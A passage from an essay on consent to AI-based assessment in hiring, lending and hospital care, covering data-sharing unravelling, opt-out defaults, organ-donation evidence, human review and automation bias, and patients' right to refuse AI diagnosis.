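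A borrower who refuses on principle can be penalised even if she is the safest of all. Suppose the 2% borrower won't share under any terms, while the others have no objection to sharing in itself. The 4% and 6% borrowers share, but the 8% and 10% borrowers don't, because being grouped with her lowers their rates. The average risk of those who don't share is about 6.7%, so she pays that rate, which is more than three times her true risk and higher than the 6% she paid before anyone could share. Her rate rises only because of what the other borrowers do.

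### Unravelling and privacy

Peppet (2011) applied this argument to personal information in *Unraveling Privacy*. Some American car insurers were offering discounts of up to 25% to drivers who let a device record how they drove. Careful drivers had good reason to accept, and Peppet asked how long it would be before refusing the device amounted to admitting to bad driving. He also described a student who learned that another woman was telling potential employers she didn't want children in the next five years. The student felt pressure to say something similar, in case employers drew conclusions from her silence.

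Better notices and clearer consent forms don't solve this problem. Peppet points out that even fully informed people may disclose information just to avoid what others would assume if they kept quiet. More control over their data can make matters worse, because an organisation can ask for anything a person is able to hand over. Theories of voluntariness differ on whether such disclosure is voluntary. On Olsaretti's, it would depend on whether the consequences of staying silent were acceptable.

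Not everyone who loses from unravelling has a strong complaint. When all five borrowers pay 6%, the safe ones subsidise the risky ones. Peppet acknowledges the objection that a bad driver has no right to a subsidy from careful ones. The safe borrower who refuses on principle has a better complaint, and so does the borrower whose risk warrants a 6% rate, because she lost her privacy even though nobody was subsidising her.

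Unravelling often stops early, as it did when sharing meant giving up privacy. According to Peppet, it can also stop when people can't prove what they say, when nobody can tell whether silence means bad news or ignorance, or when social norms discourage disclosure. Sellers of used cars on eBay, for example, post photographs because they are easy to post and a buyer can check them later, so a listing without any looks suspicious. Sellers disclose less when disclosing takes more effort.

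Bank transactions are much like the photographs in this respect. Ben could share a year of them in a minute, and he could hardly have faked them. A choice of interviewer proves nothing about an applicant, so unravelling should be weaker there. But if employers began to let applicants attach a verified AI interview score to their CVs, those with the best scores would do so first, and employers might soon have doubts about those who didn't.

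### Sharing bank data by choice

Under open banking, a customer can tell her bank to share her transactions with another firm. The European Union and the United Kingdom require banks to allow this, partly so that newer lenders can compete with them. In *Open Banking*, He, Huang and Zhou (2022) modelled how this might affect borrowers. They quote Dan Kettle of the lending firm Pheabs, who says that transactions can show repeated gambling or other expensive loans, in which case the lender might refuse the borrower or charge her more. Because borrowers with such records have an obvious reason not to share them, a lender has reason to distrust anyone who refuses.

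In the model, a traditional bank competes with an online lender for borrowers who are either good or bad risks. Each lender runs its own imperfect test. A lender that wins a borrower has to worry that its rival saw something bad and turned her away. The lender with the less accurate test has more reason to worry, so it makes fewer offers, which allows the other lender to charge more.

Before open banking, the bank can judge borrowers better than the online lender because it can see their transactions. If sharing that data makes the online lender about as good at judging them, the two compete harder and good borrowers benefit. But the online lender may also have better software and other data, so sharing could make it much better than the bank. The bank then competes less, and the online lender can raise its rates even for good borrowers.

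In a model of open banking by He and colleagues, being free to refuse to share data doesn't always protect borrowers. When sharing gives the online lender a large enough advantage, creditworthy borrowers who don't mind about privacy still share, because otherwise they would look like bad risks. Some less creditworthy borrowers don't share. Every borrower ends up worse off than before open banking, because lenders compete less for those who share and see those who don't as riskier. Borrowers who care too much about privacy to share never gain from open banking in this model, whatever its effect on competition.

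The outcome for everyone else depends on competition between lenders. If several online lenders are about equally good at judging risk, they compete and at least some borrowers gain. Ben therefore has less to fear from weak competition if he can choose among many similar lenders than if one technology company dominates the market. But all of those lenders could still penalise him for withholding information.

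Experiments confirm that borrowers value privacy, which the simplest version of unravelling leaves out. In *The Value of Privacy*, Tang varied what an online lending platform in China required applicants to disclose. More people completed their applications when the platform asked for less. Tang estimated that it was worth 230 yuan, a little over $30, to borrowers to withhold their social network ID and a contact at their employer.

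Similar evidence comes from India. In 2019 Google stopped lending apps on Android phones from using certain data stored on the phone, while nothing changed for iPhone users. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of more than 200,000 applications to one Indian lender, in which applications from Android users rose by about 26% after the change. Many potential borrowers had apparently been refusing to share this data in the only way open to them, by not applying.

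Neither study tests the main prediction about silence, because both looked at what happened when a lender asked everyone for less information, not at how lenders treat a person who declines an optional request. They suggest that unravelling would be incomplete, because some people would accept a worse rate or go without a loan to keep their data private. To measure how much worse the rate is, a researcher would need to compare offers to borrowers who shared their data with offers to borrowers who declined but had the same credit file and the same true risk.

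### Hiding the choice from whoever decides

If the trouble comes from an employer reading something into an applicant's choice, an obvious remedy is to hide that choice from the person who decides. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment did this for remote applicants. Recruiters knew whether the AI or a human had done the interview, but not whether the applicant had chosen it. Recruiters asked walk-in applicants to choose in person, so they knew what those applicants had chosen. Fewer walk-in applicants chose the AI, perhaps because it felt awkward to turn down a recruiter face to face, but the two groups differed in too many other ways to be sure.

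The method worked because most remote applicants had no choice. The researchers assigned 10,079 of them to a recruiter, and only another 1,774 chose one. A recruiter who guessed that an applicant had asked for a human would have been right about 15% of the time. If an employer let everybody choose, that guess would always be right, because only applicants who asked for a human would get one.

An employer that wants to offer everyone a choice therefore has to hide the kind of interview from whoever makes the decision as well. Anna's employer could have one member of staff handle requests and carry out interviews, and another decide from transcripts in the same format. This would cost more than PSG's usual practice, in which the same recruiter carries out and evaluates an interview. The transcripts might still reveal whether the interviewer was an AI. In the Philippines, applicants interviewed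 by AI asked fewer questions and made fewer of the small noises people make to show they are listening. The employer would also have to score both kinds of interview on the same scale, since a candidate with no green, amber or red rating would stand out on the dashboard.

Applicants need to know that the choice is hidden, or they may choose as if it were visible. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's feedback could lead to more work. They followed the AI's advice less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their work got worse as a result. These workers were using AI rather than being assessed by it, but the experiment shows that people will give up something useful to avoid making a bad impression. An applicant might likewise accept an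 interview she dislikes to avoid looking difficult.

Hiding the choice also disadvantages employers and some applicants. In Jabarian and Reshidi's first scenario, where the employer ignores the choice, the employer makes more bad hires. Their simulations favoured combining human and AI screening, and Chicago Booth suggests that protecting weaker applicants might mean assigning interviewers arbitrarily. Either approach would stop employers from inferring anything from an applicant's choice, but Anna would have no more say over how the company assessed her than she has now.

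A refusal is even harder to hide in lending, because the lender knows it has no transaction data for the borrower. Peppet discusses three kinds of rule that could limit unravelling. A "don't ask" rule stops a firm from requesting information, a "don't tell" rule stops people from volunteering it, and a "don't use" rule stops the firm from acting on it. The closest equivalent to hiding Ben's choice would be a rule against acting on his refusal. The lender would have to offer him the rate that his credit file alone would justify.

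All five borrowers would pay for this. Suppose their credit files look identical, so the lender must charge anyone who stays silent 6%. The 2% and 4% borrowers share their transactions and pay those rates. The other three stay silent and pay 6%, although their average risk is 8%, which leaves the lender an average of two points short on each of their loans. It could cover the loss by adding 1.2 points to all five rates, so that the safest borrower pays 3.2% and the silent ones pay 7.2%. That may be a reasonable price for letting people keep their bank records to themselves, and the safest borrower still pays less than the 6% she paid when nobody shared. But a rival lender that was free to penalise silence could offer her 2%, and she would probably take it. A lender that protected silent borrowers on its own would lose its safest customers, so the rule would have to apply to every lender.

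## Should AI assessment be the default?

Suppose Anna's employer lets every applicant choose assessment by software or by a recruiter, and hides each applicant's choice from whoever makes the hiring decision. Some applicants will skip the question, and the default will determine whether the software or a recruiter assesses them.

### Why people stay with a default

Switching takes effort, even if it only means filling in a form. A default can also look like a recommendation, so Anna might assume the employer thinks the software gives the better interview. Once people think of an option as something they already have, giving it up can feel like a loss. And some people don't notice the choice or don't stop to think about it. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which defaults had an advantage when people decided quickly, but little or none when they took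 longer.

Whether keeping the default counts as a choice depends on why the applicant kept it. She has made a choice of sorts if she followed what she took to be the employer's advice, but not if she never saw the question.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, with 73,675 participants. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. Results varied widely, though. Defaults had a clear effect in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten and the opposite effect in two. They worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort needed to switch made no clear difference, but few of the experiments varied it.

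### How large is the effect?

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves all of them open. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates of the effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. That may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that fail. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the correction cut the average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43.

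The corrected average has problems too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction assumes nudges' true effects are spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, the small number of negative published effects implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Maier and colleagues also accept that some nudges may work even if the average is close to zero.

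Researchers have not agreed on a figure for defaults alone that corrects for missing studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran checks suggesting that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Their 27-point figure therefore describes published experiments and is a poor forecast for any particular employer, which would have to test its own default to learn its effect.

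Defaults can also affect what people sign up for more than they affect what happens afterwards. Some American firms began automatically enrolling employees in a pension and raising their contributions over time. At firms that introduced both together, the gap in saving rates between employees hired before and after the change first appeared to be 3.5% of income. It fell to 0.8% when researchers used employees' actual behaviour, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, explain that many employees opt out of the increases, change jobs or withdraw their savings when they leave.

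### Organ donors who never said yes

The best-known evidence for the effect of defaults comes from organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared 11 European countries. In the seven with an opt-out system, an average of 98% of people counted as willing donors, compared with about 15% in the four with opt-in. Several countries have since switched to opt-out.

These percentages count people who hadn't objected, whether or not their organs ever reached a patient. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) followed five countries before and after they switched to opt-out, and found no increase in donation beyond the existing trend. Only those five of the 39 opt-out countries it identified had suitable data. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that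 switched with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations after death rose by 7%, which could be due to chance, while the number of living donors fell by 29%. Its surveys suggest one reason is that people under opt-out are more likely to believe there are already enough organs. An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019), was more favourable to opt-out but also treated it as one factor among many.

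Families also matter, because doctors in England still need their support under the opt-out law, in force since May 2020, which counts adults as having consented unless they have opted out. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, had predicted that 78% of families would agree. Its *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* (2023) reports that only 61% did between 20 May and 8 November 2022, down from 68% in the year before the law. Because the law began during the first COVID-19 lockdown, the evaluation can't show how much of the fall the law caused.

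Families refused donation in 602 (55%) of the 1,092 British cases where the law presumed consent, according to the latest annual figures from NHS Blood and Transplant (2026). When the family knew that their relative had recorded a wish to donate, almost 90% agreed. People who register may come from more supportive families, which could explain part of the gap. But Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. NHS Blood and Transplant also reports that only about 4% of the population has opted out, so opt-outs can be rare even when many relatives are reluctant.

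### Patient records and implied consent

Hospitals routinely rely on implied consent. Nurses share a patient's notes with doctors without asking the patient, who came to be treated by the whole team. *Developing health apps*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes this implied consent as universally recognised but says its limits are less clear.

The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, went beyond those limits. In 2015 it began giving Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that detected acute kidney injury without using AI. The Royal Free argued that patients had given implied consent because doctors would use the app in their care. In an October 2016 letter, the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, rejected this argument because the app was still being tested and no clinician was using it to treat anyone. She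 added that the Royal Free had made too little effort to inform patients or let them object.

In *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO ruled that the hospital group had broken data protection law and had not adequately informed patients. The regulator required a proper legal basis for the project and an audit of the trial, but it imposed no fine and let Streams keep using the data, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*.

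Petra's hospital could make a similar mistake. It can plausibly argue that by coming for a diagnosis, she implicitly agreed to let it use an AI diagnostic tool on her scan. That argument doesn't cover sending the image to the tool's maker to train the next version.

Telling people they can object isn't always enough either. The National Health Service (NHS) in England planned a scheme called care.data, which would copy family doctors' records into a central database for research and planning unless patients objected. The leaflets it sent to households in January 2014 contained no opt-out form, so patients who objected had to contact their doctors. After protests from doctors and privacy campaigners, the NHS postponed the scheme that February and abandoned it in 2016. Since 2018, patients in England have been able to opt out nationally from most uses of their confidential records for research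 and planning. The opt-out doesn't apply to their own care, so it would not let Petra refuse the tool that reads her scan.

### Four rules for 1,000 applicants

An organisation could use AI unless a person objects, use a human unless she agrees to AI, make her choose, or give her no choice. To compare these rules, imagine that Anna's employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 780 would prefer the software and 220 a recruiter. The Filipino applicants who chose an interviewer split in these proportions, although a recruiter made the final decision in their case. Suppose that 60% of each group answer an optional question, that everyone answers honestly, and that each recruiter interview takes half an hour.

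| Rule | Get software | Get a recruiter | Get the one they didn't want | Recruiters' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unless the person objects | 868 | 132 | 88 | 66 hours |
| Human unless the person agrees to AI | 468 | 532 | 312 | 266 hours |
| Forced choice | 780 | 220 | 0 | 110 hours |
| No choice, software for all | 1,000 | 0 | 220 | 0 hours |

Fewer people get an assessment they didn't want under the AI default than under the human default, but the two mistakes may not be equally bad. A person who expected the software and got a recruiter may only be inconvenienced, while someone who objects to software and is assessed by it may feel wronged by the employer. With these numbers, the human default does less harm overall only if an unwanted software assessment is more than about three and a half times as bad as an unwanted recruiter.

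Forced choice does best in the table partly because the example assumes that everyone has a preference and that nobody gives up when asked another question. Making people answer doesn't necessarily reveal a preference they already had. In an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, where answers had no consequences, 42% of people said they would become organ donors when they had to opt in, and 79% when they had to answer yes or no. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, let people in Massachusetts change their real donor status. Among the 377 who were not yet donors, requiring a yes or no produced no more registrations than offering a box to tick.

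Everyone in that experiment had the question on screen, which may be why the format mattered so little. This suggests that getting people to look at the question is more important than forcing them to answer. Asking again also helped, since 27% of non-donors signed up. An employer could likewise send a reminder before it applies a default.

### When silence counts as consent

Under the AI default, 400 of the 1,000 applicants say nothing. Hyams allows silence to be an act of consent, so an applicant who read and understood "we will use software unless you ask for a recruiter by Friday" and didn't reply could have consented. Faden and Beauchamp would also require that she meant to authorise the software, and she may only have meant to get on with her application. If consent is a waiver, the message has to make clear what her silence permits. On Olsaretti's view, her silence is voluntary if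 she knew that asking for a recruiter was an acceptable option, or if she would have chosen the software anyway.

It is much harder to say that someone consented if she never saw the message, unless missing it was her own fault. Under Miller and Wertheimer's fair-transaction account, her silence might still count as consent if the employer had made a fair effort to reach her and little was at stake, but a job is probably too important for that. The employer can't tell from its records which of the 400 read the message, so it should not record all of them as having consented.

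When human assessment is the default, silence isn't treated as consent, because software doesn't assess people who stay silent. If applicants have to choose, none can stay silent, although someone in a hurry may click whichever button comes first. If they have no choice, an applicant's silence shows only that she continued with the application, so the employer has to justify the software some other way, such as by showing that it is accurate. Offering no choice is still more honest than offering an opt-out that hardly anyone can find and treating everyone else as willing.

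### The case for an AI default

AI assessment is most attractive as the default when it is better or much faster than human assessment. If Petra's tool finds cancers that radiologists miss, a human default would deny its help to every patient who overlooked a question on a form. Most patients would probably not want that, judging by the Alabama survey of people awaiting scans.

Speed matters most for the urgency score. If Petra refused it, the hospital would have to place her in the queue some other way, perhaps by when her scan arrived. If she were seriously ill, she might wait longer. Her place also affects how long other patients wait, so whether to use the score isn't a matter for her consent alone.

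These are good reasons to use a tool, but they don't turn silence into consent. They also depend on evidence about the particular tool and the people it assesses. An organisation that sets a default has its own interests, yet people may take the default as advice. Ben's lender, for example, may be looking for profitable customers. To defend an AI default, it should therefore show that the default benefits the borrowers who stay silent.

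### The case for a human default

To object to AI, a person has to know that an organisation uses it, find out how to refuse and trust that refusing won't count against her. This is probably harder for people with less education, less time or a weaker command of the language. In clinical trials, participants with less education were less likely to know they could withdraw. If only 30% of the applicants who wanted a recruiter managed to ask for one, software would assess 154 people against their wishes under the AI default, instead of 88.

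Treating silence as a yes could also be wrong far more often for some groups than for others. NHS Blood and Transplant's evaluation covers conversations with families in England from 2015 to 2023, most of them before the opt-out law. Families agreed to organ donation for 69% of white patients but about a third of Black and Asian patients. This evidence is only suggestive, because relatives' answers aren't the patients' own.

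A human default also helps applicants who worry about what an employer will read into their choice. Every applicant who sees a recruiter under the AI default has asked for one. If seeing a recruiter is the default, the 220 who wanted one don't have to ask, and they are among 532 who get one.

But the people who miss an opt-out will also miss an opt-in, so the human default leaves them worse off if the software would have treated them better. In the example, the human default also takes four times as much of the recruiters' time as the AI default, which might persuade an employer to stop offering assessment by recruiters at all.

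### Defaults for Anna, Ben and Petra

A forced choice is probably best for Anna. She is already filling in a form, so one more question takes seconds, and the employer could give the two answers equally prominent buttons. If the employer can't spare 110 hours for interviews, it should tell applicants that they have no choice.

Ben already has to opt in to sharing his transactions, since his bank asks him to confirm, but he is not offered an alternative at that point. The lender could ask whether he wants it to use his transactions or his credit file, and use the credit file if he doesn't answer. This default is appropriate when the lender's interests conflict with his, but it would not stop the lender from charging him more for keeping his transactions private.

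The hospital could reasonably use the tool that marked Petra's scan for every patient once it had shown that the tool improved diagnosis. It should tell patients openly that it uses the tool, and not claim that they had consented. If a patient objected, the radiologist could read her scan without the marks. Using Petra's scan to train the maker's next model doesn't help diagnose her, so the hospital should do that only if she agrees.

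## What would be a real alternative to an AI decision?

If Petra refuses the AI tool, a radiologist's unaided reading helps her only if it is good and she doesn't have to wait much longer for the result. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, surveyed 42 people, many of them patients or health professionals, about rules for clinicians who use AI. One participant doubted that asking for consent would give patients a real choice: "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" Another thought patients should be able to refuse, but that refusal would not really be a right without a suitable and equally available alternative.

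### What the other route has to offer

An alternative to an AI decision should lead to the same job, loan or care, and take about as long and cost about as much as the AI route. A competent person should be in charge of it, and choosing it should not count against anyone. An organisation could offer a human route that still fails on any of these points.

| What the route should offer | How it could fail Anna | How it could fail Ben | How it could fail Petra |
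|---|---|---|---|
| The same job, loan or care | Recruiters interview only for a less well-paid post | The lender offers only £3,000 without his transactions | The hospital offers only a less detailed X-ray |
| Similar speed and cost | No recruiter is free until the places are gone | A manual check takes two weeks and costs £150 | Scans read without AI wait an extra month |
| A competent human | The recruiter has three minutes and no training | The loan officer sees only the model's risk band | The radiologist rarely reads scans unaided any more |
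| No mark against the person | The recruiter knows she avoided the software | The lender charges more to anyone who won't share data | Her record describes her as uncooperative |

No loan officer can price Ben's loan in a minute, as a model can. Waiting two days for an officer's decision would be reasonable unless somebody else is about to buy the van. Colburn's test, whether a person could reasonably be expected to bear the loss, is therefore more useful here than a fixed time limit. The test also applies to fees. A lender could argue that a £150 fee only covers the officer's time, but a borrower who doesn't have £150 can't choose to have an officer decide.

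It also matters why the human route is slower. A radiologist may need a few extra minutes to read Petra's scan without the marks, which is no penalty. But if the hospital sends every such scan to the back of the queue, it adds a delay that the reading doesn't require.

A competent human may still be a worse judge than the software. Anna can reasonably prefer a recruiter anyway, but if the employer has evidence that its recruiters make more mistakes, it should tell her before she chooses. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a "clinically reasonable" alternative exists. That standard is lower than equal care, but it is probably the right one, because a hospital can't promise equal care without a tool that outperforms its doctors.

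### What job seekers said they wanted

Wang and colleagues measured how much a human route matters to applicants compared with other features of a hiring system. They showed 1,919 American job seekers two imaginary systems side by side and asked which they would rather be evaluated by. Each person did this eight times. A computer picked the features of each system at random:

- who decided (the AI alone, a human after the AI had screened applicants, or a human after the AI had made suggestions)
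- the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%)
- whether applicants got a meaningful explanation
- whether they could have a human evaluation from the start
- whether a human would re-review a rejection
- whether the system had an independent bias audit.

This is called a conjoint experiment. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices by averaging over the others.

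| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides, with AI suggestions or screening | 27.2 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| A human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 points |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

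People chose systems in which the AI decided alone 32% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if nobody had cared who made the decision. Giving a human the decision affected their choices about as much as wrongly rejecting 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. The difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance.

In the Philippines experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, but a recruiter made the decision either way. This may not conflict with the demand for a human, because people may care more about who decides than about who asks the questions. If so, Anna's employer could keep its recorded interviews and still meet much of that demand, as long as a recruiter really decided.

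People liked having AI screen applicants before a human decides (25.7 points) almost as much as having AI make suggestions to a human who decides (28.7 points), although with screening the AI alone decides on applicants like Anna. Either respondents were content for a human to decide among those who passed, or many didn't notice the difference.

### Do people want an appeal only to fix mistakes?

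An applicant might value an appeal because it can reverse a wrong decision, or because being heard by a person is a form of respect. These reasons predict different responses to the system's error rate. Suppose reviewers correct half of all wrongful rejections. Appeals would then help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 10% of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30%. Someone who wanted an appeal only to fix mistakes should therefore want it much more at the higher error rate.

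Wang and colleagues found no such pattern. The effect of offering an appeal was 0.1 percentage points larger at a 30% error rate than at 10%. An ordinary statistical test can miss a real difference if a study has too few participants, so they used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would be negligible. They would conclude that an effect had held steady only if the 90% confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the change, fell entirely within that limit. For appeals, the interval ran from −2.0 to +2.2 points. The effects of offering a human option from the start and of a bias audit also met this criterion.

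The effect of human involvement did not grow as the software's error rate rose. It was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted humans involved to fix errors, the effect should have grown. But the drop was not statistically significant under another method of analysis, so it isn't safe to conclude that people want humans less when the software is bad.

These results count against the idea that people value procedure only for the errors it corrects. They are consistent with people valuing it partly for its own sake. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve the outcome. But respondents might instead have doubted that a bad employer's appeals process would work, which would offset the greater need for one. They might have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the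 system made fewer errors than stated. Or they may have just counted each system's useful features without thinking about how those features worked together.

The choices were also imaginary, and the respondents, recruited through Prolific, had to pick one of the two systems even if they disliked both. The experiment attached no drawbacks to any feature, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Most importantly, respondents read only that a human evaluation or re-review was "available", which could mean an experienced recruiter who watches the whole interview or a clerk who glances at the score. The results therefore can't show how much applicants would value a poor evaluation or re-review.

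Even so, applicants may still want an appeal after an employer's software improves. At the lowest error rate in the experiment, people were 15 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered an appeal.

### Before the decision or after it

The job seekers valued the right to appeal slightly more than the option of being assessed by a human from the start, but only the second lets Anna refuse assessment by software. By the time she appeals, the software has already scored her, so the right to appeal can't make her earlier yes count as decision consent.

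An appeal usually costs the employer less than offering human review from the start, because successful applicants have no reason to appeal. But it can correct only the errors that people challenge. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 20 of 100 qualified applicants, a quarter of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects half of those errors. Two or three people would have their rejections reversed, and 17 or 18 would remain wrongly rejected.

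Having a human decide from the start avoids this loss, but exposes applicants to the human's mistakes. If recruiters wrongly reject 30 of every 100 qualified applicants, Anna is more likely to be wrongly rejected by a recruiter than by the software. Respondents in the conjoint experiment couldn't compare these risks, because Wang and colleagues gave them the system's error rate but not the human's.

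The more useful route depends on the case. Ben's main problem is a deleted payment, which nobody could have told him about in advance, so he needs someone who can look at his invoice and recalculate the rate. Speed would also matter to him. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Petra needs a good reading from the start, because someone wrongly given the all-clear has no reason to appeal.

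Anna would benefit from both. If she missed the question about a recruiter, she could still ask after being rejected for someone to watch her recording. For this to help, the employer would have to keep a few places open until it had dealt with the appeals. Otherwise the reviewer could agree that she deserved a place after all the places had been filled.

### Reviewers who repeat the machine's answer

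A reviewer who opens Anna's file sees a red score first. If automation bias leads him to trust it, she gets the same answer again. According to *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023), there is ample evidence, including from studies of doctors reading mammograms and ECGs, that physicians rely too heavily on computer advice or substitute it for their own judgement. Time pressure, complacency, trust in the software and task complexity all contribute, and they could all affect a recruiter with hundreds of rejections to check.

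This evidence is mostly about people using a computer's advice to make an initial decision. A reviewer who knows that someone has complained may be more alert, but that doesn't guarantee a better decision. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which letting people intervene made them more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

The share of refusals that reviewers uphold is hard to interpret. If they uphold 97%, they may be approving the software's decisions without checking them, or the software may nearly always be right. An organisation could find out more by hiding the software's scores from reviewers in some cases. If reviewers reject 80 of 100 applications without seeing the scores, and 97 of 100 similar ones when they can see them, the scores are changing about 17 decisions in every hundred. Some of those changes may be improvements, but those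 applicants are not getting an independent judgement.

The reviewer should watch the recording and write down a view before seeing the score. The reviewer should also be someone who didn't make the original decision and has time to look at whatever the applicant sends. New information is especially useful in Ben's case, because a loan officer who sees only "medium risk" can do little except repeat it. Seeing the deleted payment and Ben's invoice would give the officer grounds to disagree.

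Similar safeguards have mattered in court. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes an Austrian case about whether decisions were solely automated. Factors that counted against calling them solely automated included training staff to assess cases independently, keeping records and discussing the results with the people affected. Legal definitions of human review vary, but an organisation could adopt all of these practices whatever the law requires.

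Running the same software again is not a review. Ploug and Holm point out that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same data, so it will repeat any error. A doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis can change her mind, though she may be reluctant to.

### A right to refuse AI in medical care

Ploug and Holm defend a right to refuse AI, which would let patients insist that physicians alone diagnose them and plan their treatment. They base this right mainly on patients' rational concerns about society, which must rest on reasons that other citizens could accept. They have also given reasons closer to the patient's own care: doctors help patients work out what they value, and AI systems can be biased and hard to understand.

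Basing the right on rational concerns is a problem because a hospital would have to judge whether a patient's worries about society were reasonable. Doctors don't do this when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. It would be simpler to base the right on respect for the patient's choice, whatever her reasons, and limit the right where using it would harm other people or cost too much.

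#### AI that nobody can switch off

This right covers who makes the diagnosis, not which machines the hospital uses, so Hatherley's objection that hospitals would need a second set of equipment doesn't apply. Petra could demand that a radiologist interpret her image without the tool's marks, but she could not demand a different scanner if the hospital's scanner used AI to sharpen its images.

It is harder to say what counts as an alternative when software helps a doctor think. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) discusses hospitals where a large language model may draft notes, look up research, estimate risks and suggest treatments. A patient who refuses "AI" may object to only one of these uses. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues recommend that the doctor ask what worries her, work out which uses the hospital can avoid, and explain any drawbacks. For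 example, if Petra mainly objected to her scan leaving the hospital, a tool that ran on the hospital's own computers might satisfy her.

Temsah and colleagues also distinguish between asking a hospital not to do something and asking it to provide something extra. A patient has a strong claim that the hospital should not send her records to an outside company, but a weaker claim to a separate service with its own staff and systems. This distinction is useful, but a refusal often involves both kinds of request. When Petra asks the hospital not to use the marks, she is also asking a radiologist to work without them.

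The law gives patients limited help. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that patients in the United Kingdom can refuse treatment for any reason, but that it is less clear whether they can stop AI from analysing slides of their tissue. So Petra could refuse the biopsy, but if she had it, she might have no right to insist that only a human examine the sample. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) finds no specific right in the European Union to refuse automated medical decisions. The right to physical integrity would let a patient refuse an operation by a robot, but it wouldn't guarantee her a surgeon instead, and if none were available, refusing the robot would mean going without the operation.

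#### When human care is worse

Another objection is that patients who refuse AI may get worse care. Competent adults can already refuse treatment that would help them, so this risk doesn't justify denying them the choice, but it does make refusing less attractive. A member of the public in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, discussing decisions for someone who can't make their own, would refuse AI if it only made things faster. If only AI could do the job, they would accept it unhappily and feel "kind of forced to".

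If a lack of options undermines consent only when someone unfairly limits them, it matters why human care is worse. If a tool detects cancers that no radiologist can see, the hospital takes nothing away from Petra by using it. But if its radiologists have lost the skill of reading scans unaided because the hospital stopped giving them practice, the hospital is partly responsible for her lack of a good alternative. One of Smith and Ives's respondents worried about this. Ploug and Holm cite a study in which family doctors felt that electronic records had reduced their clinical knowledge and confidence, but that doesn't show that AI will make radiologists worse at their jobs.

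Regular practice without the tool would help radiologists keep the human route usable. Patients who accept AI would benefit too, since the tool may sometimes fail and radiologists need to be able to spot its mistakes.

Some patients will prefer AI to a human alternative. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that people have a claim to medical AI where it significantly improves care. Ploug and Holm agree that patients should be able to choose a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to be better, even if no doctor can explain it. A hospital that respected both preferences would have to offer AI to patients who wanted it and a doctor's own judgement to those who didn't.

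#### What a refusal costs other patients

Refusals also take up time that doctors could spend on other patients. How much time depends on what the hospital has to do. If a radiologist reads 60 scans a day, one patient in 20 refuses the tool, and each refusal adds two minutes, the day's work takes only six minutes longer. Keeping a second team of radiologists for patients who refuse AI would take up far more of doctors' time, and other patients could reasonably object if it lengthened their wait.

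Temsah and colleagues therefore think that hospitals should respect a refusal where this is safe and feasible, but should not have to maintain a complete parallel service. They also say that refusing should not put patients at a disadvantage. It is hard to do both if the only human service is much slower. A hospital can at least avoid adding to the disadvantage and tell patients how long they will wait.

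### A second opinion instead of a refusal

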